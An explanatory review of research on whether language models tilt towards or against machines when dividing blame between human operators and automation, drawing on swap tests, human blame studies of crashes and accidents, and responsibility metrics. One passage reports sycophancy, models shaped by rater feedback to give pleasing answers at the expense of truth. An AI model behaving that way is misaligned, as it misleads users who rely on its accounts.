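# Do language models favour automation when they discuss AI and human roles?

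## What a pro-automation tilt is and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask these chatbots questions about automation, such as why a control system failed, whether a clinic should rely on a diagnostic tool, or how much supervision a machine needs. The answers would have a *pro-automation tilt* if they systematically favoured machines more than the evidence in each case supports. Researchers have found both this tilt and its opposite.

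Suppose a pumping station has software that should sound an alarm when oil pressure drops in a pump. One night the pressure drops, but no alarm sounds. The supervisor on shift has the reading on a screen but does not notice it, and the pump seizes. The station's manager asks a language model for a one-sentence summary. It might write "The supervisor failed to notice the falling pressure, which the software had not flagged" or "The software failed to flag the falling pressure, and the supervisor did not notice it." Both sentences are true and contain the same facts, but the first makes the supervisor the subject and mentions the software only in a subordinate clause, while the second leads with the software.

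A tilt would be a pattern over many cases. A single sentence like this can't establish one, since some party has to be the grammatical subject. The station is an example of *shared control*, in which a person and a machine can both affect the outcome. The supervisor is the *operator*, the person who runs, supervises or can override the automated system. *Causal responsibility* is how far an agent's action brought about the outcome, and it is separate from *blame*, which is moral criticism. Either party could have saved the pump, so their causal responsibility is arguably equal, but blame depends on what each could fairly be expected to do. If the supervisor had forty screens to watch, blaming them would come close to what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where an operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

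### Four behaviours that can come apart

The model could favour machines in several ways, and different questions from the manager would test each one. The manager could ask who was at fault, which tests how the model assigns blame. They could ask whether to rely on the software or on a supervisor next month, which tests trust and delegation. They could ask how to spend next year's budget, which tests whether the model recommends AI. Or they could ask which of two incident reports is better, one by a colleague and one by a chatbot, which tests how the model judges machine-made work. Self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others, can affect this last judgement.

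A lean in one of these does not imply a lean in another, so each has to be tested separately. Someone who expects a great deal of machines may recommend them warmly and also condemn them harshly when they fail. Answers can differ even within trust and delegation. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms. The models rated the experts higher, which looks like algorithm aversion, the habit of trusting an algorithm less than a person with the same record. But when the models were shown track records and asked to bet on an expert or an algorithm, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had performed worse.

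### How wording can lean without any intention

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model processes a very large body of raw text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out that nothing in this objective requires a model to weigh the values at stake when it answers a moral question. If the accident reports in the training text mostly open with the operator's mistake, then "The supervisor failed to" is simply a likelier opening than "The software failed to". (Whether they do is an empirical matter.)

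The second stage, *post-training*, shapes how the model answers users. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more probable. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) describes a known side effect called sycophancy, in which models produce answers that appeal to raters at the expense of truth. Raters who like upbeat answers about technology could shift a model's wording in the same way, without anyone intending it.

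### Three baselines

To call an answer tilted is to compare it with something, and studies in this area use three different baselines.

One baseline is the record of outcomes. In the betting experiment, Bo and colleagues gave each model ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the true result each time. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the researchers randomised which was which and the order in which they appeared. An unbiased bettor would back each side half the time. This is the firmest baseline of the three because it allows for cases where the machine deserves more credit. If the station's software had caught 95 of the last 100 faults and its supervisors 70, a model could recommend the software on that record without being biased. Blame has no such record, so this baseline can't be used to judge how much of the seized pump is the supervisor's fault.

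Human judgements can fill that gap. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions about car crashes that earlier researchers had already put to people in China and the United States. The comparison shows whether a model answers differently from those people, but not whether the people were right. Participants in the earlier studies judged machines more harshly than human drivers for the same harm, and Chu and colleagues leave open whether that is prejudice or a reasonable decision to hold an advanced and unfamiliar technology to a higher standard.

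People's judgments of blame also differ between studies. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine. In the experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people often blamed machine and human drivers similarly when they had similar roles. So a model that blamed both parties equally would look neutral compared with one sample and lenient towards machines compared with another.

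The third baseline is the model's own answer in a *swap test*, in which researchers ask the same question twice and swap only the human or machine identity. This requires no record or survey. If nothing else changed, any difference between the answers is due to the identity. The test can't show whether either answer is correct.

That proviso is hard to meet because machines and people have different abilities and duties. A supervisor may hear a bearing grinding and may have a legal duty that no program can have, while software can check hundreds of readings a second. A model that answers differently after the swap may be responding, perhaps rightly, to those differences. Sometimes the wording itself also adds a fact. In the first study by Chu and colleagues, the human version asked about "the driver", while the machine version asked about the automated driving system "and its manufacturer",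 so some of the extra blame in the machine version could belong to the manufacturer.

Even when a prompt is perfectly worded, a model can fill in details that the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products. When the price in the prompt went up, the model also raised the prices it supplied for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, though both should have stayed the same. Its demand curve rose and then fell as prices increased, while a survey of about 1,000 Americans produced the usual downward slope. If a prompt replaces "supervisor" with "software", the model may likewise fill in a different maintenance history or level of fatigue. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) observes that people do this too.

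Gui and Toubia discuss two remedies. Researchers can spell out the missing details, which helps somewhat but makes those details unnaturally prominent. They can also tell the model how the experiment works, which improved the simulations in every model tested. The second remedy is better suited to predicting shoppers, which is Gui and Toubia's purpose, than to testing for bias, because a model told that the researcher is swapping humans and machines could well give an even-handed answer for that reason alone.

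### A worked example

Here is a small swap test with invented numbers. The pumping station now has a lookout, who must raise the alarm, and a checker, who reviews the readings every hour. Both miss the fault. In one version the lookout is a person and the checker is software, and in the other they swap roles. The prompt gives both parties the same readings, the same time and the same authority to stop the pump. The researcher asks the model which of them deserves more blame, listing the two options in each order. The researcher runs each combination 100 times and counts the answers that blame the lookout.

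| Who is the lookout | Lookout printed first | Checker printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 | 52 |
| Software | 68 | 36 |

Averaged over the two orders, the lookout takes the blame in 66% of runs when it is a person and 52% when it is software. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a neat way to split such a pair. Write *p*₊ for the first share and *p*₋ for the second. The difference,

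*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ = 0.66 − 0.52 = 0.14,

is the pull of identity: being human attracts an extra 14 percentage points of blame. The other quantity,

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 = 0.66 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.18,

is what remains once identity cancels out. It runs from −1 to +1, and here it shows a mild tendency to blame the lookout, whoever that is.

Printed order has an even larger effect in this table. The lookout takes the blame in 74% of runs when it comes first and 44% when it comes second, a difference of 30 points. A researcher who always printed the human first would compare the 80% with the 36% and report a 44-point bias against people. Another who tested the same model but always printed the software first would compare the 52% with the 68% and report a 16-point bias against software. The order therefore has to vary, either at random or in equal shares.

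Wording has to vary too. Suppose a researcher writes the case in five ways, using phrases such as "blame", "fault" and "who should have caught this", and gets identity pulls of 0.14, 0.22, 0.05, −0.03 and 0.17. The mean is 0.11, but with only five wordings the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.23, which just includes zero. Another thousand runs of the same five prompts would barely narrow the interval. Huang similarly notes that in a study of 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas, the trials make each estimate steady, but the number of dilemmas limits how far the result generalises.

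### How far presentation alone can move an answer

The order effect in the invented table is realistic. Oh and Demberg re-examined an earlier study that had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. With Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost every moral preference that the study would have reported. They also found that, in the original scenarios, the option that spared pets over humans was Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2, so a model that mostly answered "Case 1" would appear to value pets above people.

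After balancing the scenarios, the researchers tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer across all 16 versions in only 12.61% of dilemmas. When one option killed people and the other spared them, it chose correctly more than 99% of the time on average under the "Case" labels. So it could follow the task, but it answered the hard choices inconsistently.

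Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Huang tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, and in every configuration the form of the answer biased the responses in at least one way. The test asks "do you approve?" and, separately, "do you oppose?" A coherent respondent who says yes to one says no to the other. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero is coherent. Of that, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored close to zero (−0.08), but it showed a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels. Shuffling the order of the options could not have revealed this pull. Reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. The effects were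 largest where the model was close to undecided, as it often is in cases of shared control.

The way a story is told can also change a model's judgment. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models assign fault. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as asking the same question twice. Retelling the dispute from a different point of view changed 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault changed about half the time when the researchers altered the story, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. In the pumping station example, a model's answer may depend a good deal on whether the supervisor or an inspector tells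 the story.

Free-text answers avoid some of this. Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had a second model classify it. Classifiers from two developers agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. But the instruction to decide still seems to strongly affect the answers. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the dispute, with no instruction, 21% of responses gave no verdict, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

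Averaging over orders, as in the worked example, can hide how much the answers depend on order. Wasson and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, and built rankings from the answers. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or whether a consistent ranking existed, in 26 of 30 sets. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same moral hierarchy, but for three of them the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets behind it. The researchers ran the models without reasoning and read only the first token of each answer, so the instability may be less severe in ordinary use. Even so, anyone reporting a swap test should publish every cell of the table along with the mean.

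A model's answers can become more consistent without becoming better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), extra training reduced how often verdicts flipped with the order of the options, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the trained model still agreed with both sides of the same conflict, depending on who told the story, about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%). A swap test can also miss errors. If a model always blamed a checker that had no access to the controls, whether the checker was human or software, its identity pull would be zero even though its verdicts were wrong.

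## How people and investigators divide blame between operators and machines

Human judgements of blame provide a baseline for testing language models. They also appear in the models' training text, which includes news stories and accident reports. Whether people put more blame on the operator or the machine depends largely on who had control and who else could be blamed.

### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

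Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

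The accident began when maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automatic systems shut the reactor down, as they should have. But a relief valve opened and jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The backup supply couldn't replace it because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, decided that there was too much water, and shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the core melted.

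Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later Associated Press story opened with operators who had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But such stories leave out the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of problems with the pipe, and the designers who gave the control room no gauge for the water. Elish notes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, not the designer's.

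People do sometimes blame the machine. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and a 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed a fatal dose to "Computer Mistake". Elish points to two differences from Three Mile Island. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. The story also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish chose these cases to illustrate how a crumple zone forms, so they are not evidence of how often accident coverage contains one.

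### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and the operator, a safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame.

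The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second at that point, to prevent violent stops for false alarms. The safety driver heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

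The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

Uber had set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies thought Volvo's system was incompatible with Uber's, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and perfect sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one, and it rarely used its recordings to check whether the remaining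 driver was paying attention.

A summary that reports only one of these findings is accurate but incomplete, and the impression it gives depends on which finding it reports.

| Finding kept | Story it tells |
|---|---|
| The safety driver was looking at her phone | A careless employee let a car kill someone |
| The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian | A self-driving car wasn't ready for the road |
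| Uber switched off the backup braking and removed the second driver | A company cut its safety margins on public roads |

Real accounts of the crash did much the same. Elish recounts that, days afterwards, Tempe's police chief suspected Uber was probably not at fault and wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. On 6 November 2019, when the NTSB had released its evidence but not its conclusions, Fortune (2019) described the software's failures before discussing the driver. Smart Cities Dive opened its brief with the finding that the car had not stopped because nobody had programmed it to react to jaywalkers.

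Two weeks after the Fortune article, the NTSB adopted a statement giving the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors, then the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Pages of the findings describe the software's mistakes, but the main clause of the probable cause mentions the software only as something the driver failed to monitor. A language model trained on this material could begin its account with either the driver or the software, with good precedent for both.

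Tempe only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, although Elish, writing before the final report, discusses it as a possible case. The driver could have prevented the death. But the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it.

### When both err, and when one acts alone

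In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad and colleagues tested how people judge crashes of this kind. They wrote stories about a car with a main driver and a second driver who can override the first, and made each a person or a machine. In some stories the main driver is on a safe course and the second wrongly swerves into a pedestrian, so only one of them errs. In others, as in Tempe, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to step in, so both do. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility for each driver. (For a machine driver, the researchers averaged the ratings of the car and the company that made it.)

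When only one driver erred, that driver took the blame, with no significant difference between people and machines. When both erred, the machine was blamed less. In the second study, 382 participants judged the shared-control cars. A fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian received a blame score of 75.6. When a human was supervising and also missed the danger, the machine's score fell to 59.5, while the human's was about 70. With the roles reversed, the human driver scored about 73 and the supervising machine 48.5. The machine's score was therefore at least 16 points lower when it shared control with a person, though its own mistake was just as bad.

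The first study, with 786 participants, showed the same kind of discount. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so the discount did not come from a belief that machines are less able. It disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and five, so it may not extend to accidents that involve a moral dilemma. Awad and colleagues compare their result with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry, but the press focused mainly on the driver, and its coverage included an unfounded rumour about a Harry Potter film.

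The same thing happens outside driving. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member bank team that makes a harmful lending mistake, such as turning down applicants from a protected group. The story doesn't show which member caused it. Participants said how responsible one human member was, and the researchers varied whether the other member was an AI or a human.

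In all four studies (302, 602, 296 and 601 participants), participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The smallest gap (47.8 against 40.8) came from the first study, which used a single question. The largest (65.6 against 51.4) was for serious misconduct judged by an outsider, but even a filing error produced an 11-point gap. Participants who imagined being the human member also assigned themselves more responsibility when working with an AI (55.6) than with a colleague (45.3).

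Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as carrying out a task within limits that others had set, so they saw the human as the one who could have questioned the result. Participants' beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the effect, nor did feeling that AI threatened their own worth. The researchers did not preregister the studies. Every story was about bank loans, so the evidence for the effect in lending is stronger than the evidence that it extends to other settings.

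People tend to blame a machine more than a human when the story involves no second party. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies using stories in which a lone driver makes a mistake and crashes. In the first, 198 people read six stories, and in the second, another 317 people read five. Each participant read only about human drivers or only about machines. In both studies participants blamed the machines more overall, though in the second the difference was inconclusive for simple situations. Liu and Du (2022) also found harsher judgements of machines, as did Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), whose vignettes other researchers later reused on language models.

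In the second of these studies, average blame per story fell from about 73 points in simple situations to 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines more than humans in both unfamiliar and complex situations. Franklin and colleagues had thought that people might excuse a machine in unfamiliar situations, where machines struggle, and a human in complex ones, where humans do. Participants also thought machines were more likely to make a mistake, so they weren't punishing machines for falling short of high expectations.

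In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy had 940 people judge a human driver who used a warning system. The system was either an AI that spoke, an AI that vibrated the steering wheel, or an ordinary instrument without AI. Participants insisted that all three were just tools, yet they held the AI versions partly responsible for the outcome, and more so when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver had one. Bahrami suggests that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it. An observer who does this could overrate an assistant's record by giving it too much credit for successes, even if they judge its failures fairly.

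### Control, and who else is available

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine alone with a human alone. Awad and colleagues compared a machine and a human in the same car, and Nyilasy and colleagues compared the same human with different partners. A machine that acts alone has full control, and no person is there to share the blame. When a person is also present, people seem to assume that the person was in charge or could at least have stepped in.

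In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) directly tested how control affects blame, using a story about a user, an AI system and some hacked bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 73.7 and the user's at 49.7. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made almost no further difference.

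But control can't be the only factor. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants then judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the human was following detailed orders. They may have believed that only the human could refuse an order. Nyilasy and colleagues give a similar explanation for their bank teams.

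People blame operators who have even a small amount of control over a machine's decisions. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments, with 780 participants in total, about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency and wrongly gives low priority to a patient, who then dies. In one version a nurse had to approve each decision, in another the nurse could only intervene when necessary, and in a third the system ran without the nurse. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility very similarly in the first two versions and very differently in the third. Their ratings for the AI were effectively the same in all three.

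The second experiment also varied how well the system was designed, meaning whether it responded to the considerations that matter to the people in charge and whether anyone understood its abilities and limits. Bad design raised the ratings of the hospital's IT staff and its board but had no significant effect on the nurse's. We would expect this result if the nurse were a moral crumple zone, blamed just as much when the system was badly designed.

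How people assign responsibility also depends on the list of possible culprits. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI as less of one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead removed a culprit in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, and to divide fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

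Some of the AI's share of the blame often went to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the AI, the more obvious recipient. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The range is too wide to support a precise claim, but even at the low end, refusing to blame a machine can shift blame onto people who had little to do with its design. A language model that avoids blaming software, perhaps because software isn't a moral agent, could shift blame in the same way.

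### Measuring what the operator contributed

All these studies describe how people do assign responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead calculate how much of the outcome was the operator's doing. Suppose a piece of software gives a signal *Y*, such as an alarm or no alarm, and the operator then takes an action *X*. The operator's share of causal responsibility is

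Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the operator's actions, −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), which measures in bits how unpredictable they are. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is how unpredictable they remain once the signal is known. The share is 0 if the operator always does what the signal indicates, since no unpredictability remains, and 1 if knowing the signal doesn't help predict what the operator will do.

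In an invented set of 100 checks at the pumping station, the software raises 20 alarms. The supervisor stops the pump after 18 of the alarms and on 8 of the 80 checks without one. That makes 26 stops, so *H*(*X*) is about 0.83 bits. The supervisor departs from the software's signal 10% of the time, whether or not there is an alarm, so *H*(*X* | *Y*) is about 0.47 bits. The supervisor's share is 0.47 / 0.83, or 57%. It can be this high for someone who follows the software nine times out of ten because the formula measures a share of the unpredictability, not a share of the decisions.

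The human's share of responsibility depends heavily on how well the human and the software each perform. Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human. When the software was more than twice as good as the human at telling them apart, a rational human's share fell below 20%, and at three times as good it was close to zero. When the two were equally good, the share was 40% to 60% if both were accurate and 60% to 80% if both were poor. If the human and the designers placed very different values on the possible outcomes, the human relied less on the software and the share went up, even when the software was much better. Adding a person to a system therefore doesn't ensure that the person has much influence over what it does.

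*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the formula to a dairy in Israel with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. Such a report is correct 99.975% of the time. The operator's own judgement is right about 90% of the time, so even when the operator suspects that the tank still holds milk, the chance that it is empty is about 99.8%.

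An operator with such a suspicion can climb a ladder and look, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for looking and about 11 for flushing. The best policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who follows it has a share of exactly zero.

The researchers then told five people at the dairy about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker put it at or near the maximum. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, as five people are too few to show anything general. But Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and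 Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had already compared the model with people's behaviour in a laboratory, where participants also gave more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation. In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, outsiders likewise gave the human beside an AI 64.1 points, while people in that role gave themselves 55.6.

The supervisor at the dairy had a case, however, because in the story the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The zero depends on which options the modeller includes, and this calculation allows only two responses to an alert, flushing the tank or climbing the ladder. It leaves out a phone call, which would have taken almost no effort.

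More fundamentally, the number is a poor measure of blame because the formula doesn't distinguish good judgement from bad. A supervisor would score 1 even for ignoring the software and tossing a coin. A safety driver who never touched the wheel would score 0 whether she was watching the road or a television show, because the software would determine everything the car did. Yet the driver in Tempe is accused of doing nothing when she should have acted. The model also doesn't account for time, so a warning 0.2 seconds before impact counts the same as one that leaves a minute to respond.

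The original formula also averages over many events, while blame is usually about one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the formula to single past events, as a tool for investigators, but leaves the effects of time to future work. Douer and Meyer discuss an older, rival measure that starts from the single event. It gives each party a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that party's action to decide the outcome.

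The two measures can disagree completely. At the pumping station, the supervisor had the pressure reading on a screen and could have saved the pump with nothing else changed, so *N* is 0 and the older measure gives a responsibility of 1. If the supervisor only ever acts on the software's alarms, the ResQu share is 0. Neither measure accounts for whether one person could reasonably be expected to watch forty screens.

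## How language models assign blame when automation fails

The most direct evidence on whether language models favour machines comes from stories about car crashes, and it suggests the opposite. In 2023, GPT-4 blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same harm. But the models held the machine less responsible in some of the stories. None of the stories included mistakes by both a person and a machine, the situation in which a bias towards automation would matter most to an operator.

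### GPT-4 and the machine driver

Chu and colleagues gave crash stories to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated each new chat as a separate participant. One story came from Liu and Du, who had given it to 325 people in China. In it, a person and an automated driving system share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. In one version a news report attributes the crash to the human driver, and in the other to the automated system. The researchers asked each model in Chinese to rate blame from 1 to 10, in about 90 chats per version.

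GPT-4 gave the machine an average of 9.01 and the human 8.30. The Chinese participants also rated the machine higher, by a slightly smaller margin (7.92 against 7.42). GPT-4 rated the machine higher on causal responsibility too (9.73 against 9.32). GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference on either question.

Both models' training text might have included that story or a summary of the results, so Chu and colleagues wrote a new story. In one version, a driver working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid a car that has suddenly changed lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In the other, a fully automated vehicle does the same. In November 2023 the researchers gave the story to 259 people in China and ran 234 chats with each model, this time in English. The average blame ratings were as follows.

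| Who judged | Human driver | Machine driver | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

GPT-4 blamed the machine almost exactly as much as people did but blamed the human driver much less, so its gap between the two was wider. This suggests leniency towards an unlucky human more than harshness towards machines. In the shared car, GPT-4 rated both the human and the machine above people's average ratings. This difference is probably because the shared-car news report blamed the driver, whereas in this case another car forced the swerve.

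### An effect size inflated by uniform answers

The last column of the table makes GPT-4's bias look five times as large as people's. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*.

Dividing the gap by the spread of the answers gives a *d* of 0.59 for people (1.49 / 2.53) and just over 3 for GPT-4 (2.92 / 0.95). GPT-4's gap is only about twice the human one in points on the scale, and the rest of the difference in *d* arises because its answers vary less. The distortion is clearer for GPT-3.5, whose gap is smaller than people's even though its *d* is more than double theirs. If the models' answers had varied as much as people's, *d* would be about 1.15 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for GPT-3.5.

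The answers vary so little because all 234 chats come from one model given the same prompt, so they differ only through the randomness with which the model picks each word. The human participants also differ in age, driving experience and opinions about technology. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, found the same pattern when they repeated eight psychology experiments on four models. The models tended to exaggerate effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less.

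A user can adjust this variation through the "temperature" setting, which controls randomness. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1 to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied, while Chu and colleagues used the default. A statistic that depends on this setting is a poor guide to how strongly a model leans, and the difference in points is a better one.

Chu and colleagues think the result on the new story suggests that GPT-4 wasn't simply copying human answers. That inference is weaker than it looks, because they modelled the new story on existing ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers changed the meaning of familiar moral scenarios by altering a few words. People's ratings changed, but the ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini barely did. The models rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners as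 about as moral as one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners. A model that treats an altered story like the original could also treat a new crash story like the stories in its training data.

### When the models held the car less responsible

The remaining stories are about bad luck and come from Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines*, a set of experiments that randomly assigned about 5,900 people to read about either humans or machines. In two of the stories a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of a car, and in the other two a tree falls. Hidalgo's American participants judged the driverless car more harshly than a human driver in every respect. They rated its action as more harmful, more intentional and less morally right, and they held the car more responsible.

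GPT-4's ratings agreed with theirs on harm and moral rightness, but not on intention or responsibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rated the driverless car's action 0.08 higher than the human driver's for harm, 0.08 lower for moral rightness and 0.08 lower for intention. It also rated the car less responsible than the human driver in both falling-tree stories. GPT-3.5 rated the car less responsible in all four stories, by an average of 0.07.

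In their explanations, the models usually wrote that driverless cars follow programmed algorithms and "do not possess intentions or consciousness". They also wrote that developers and operators should share the responsibility. Mentioning operators is the closest these results come to a moral crumple zone, since it shifts some of the car's blame to a person. However, the researchers asked only about the driver or the car, so the results don't show how much the models would have blamed the operator, or whether they would have blamed the developer more.

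These explanations may not describe what produced the ratings because, as Almeida and colleagues point out, a model has no special insight into its own workings. When GPT-4 rated causal responsibility in the supermarket story, it gave the same reason for the human's rating and the machine's, which was that each had failed to handle the situation safely. That doesn't explain why the two ratings were nearly a point and a half apart (6.45 and 7.89).

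### Whom the question names

Chu and colleagues suggest that the models' answers on responsibility changed because the questions were about different targets. In the supermarket and shared-car stories, the question covered the machine and its manufacturer together, while in the bad-luck stories it covered only the car. A model that holds the manufacturer mostly responsible could consistently give the pair a high score and the car alone a low one.

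The supermarket story is also unbalanced because the machine question asks about the car and its manufacturer, while the human question asks about the driver but not the supermarket chain. GPT-4's score of 6.72 therefore covers a machine and a company, while its 3.80 covers one employee. To make the comparison even, a researcher could add the supermarket chain to the human question or drop the manufacturer from the machine question. If the car alone then scored 4, almost all of the apparent bias against machines would be blame for the manufacturer.

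Nobody has run that check, and the existing data can't replace it. The question about the bad-luck stories also used a different scale, and it was about whether the driver was responsible "for the action" instead of how far the driver caused a death. Either difference could have altered the answers.

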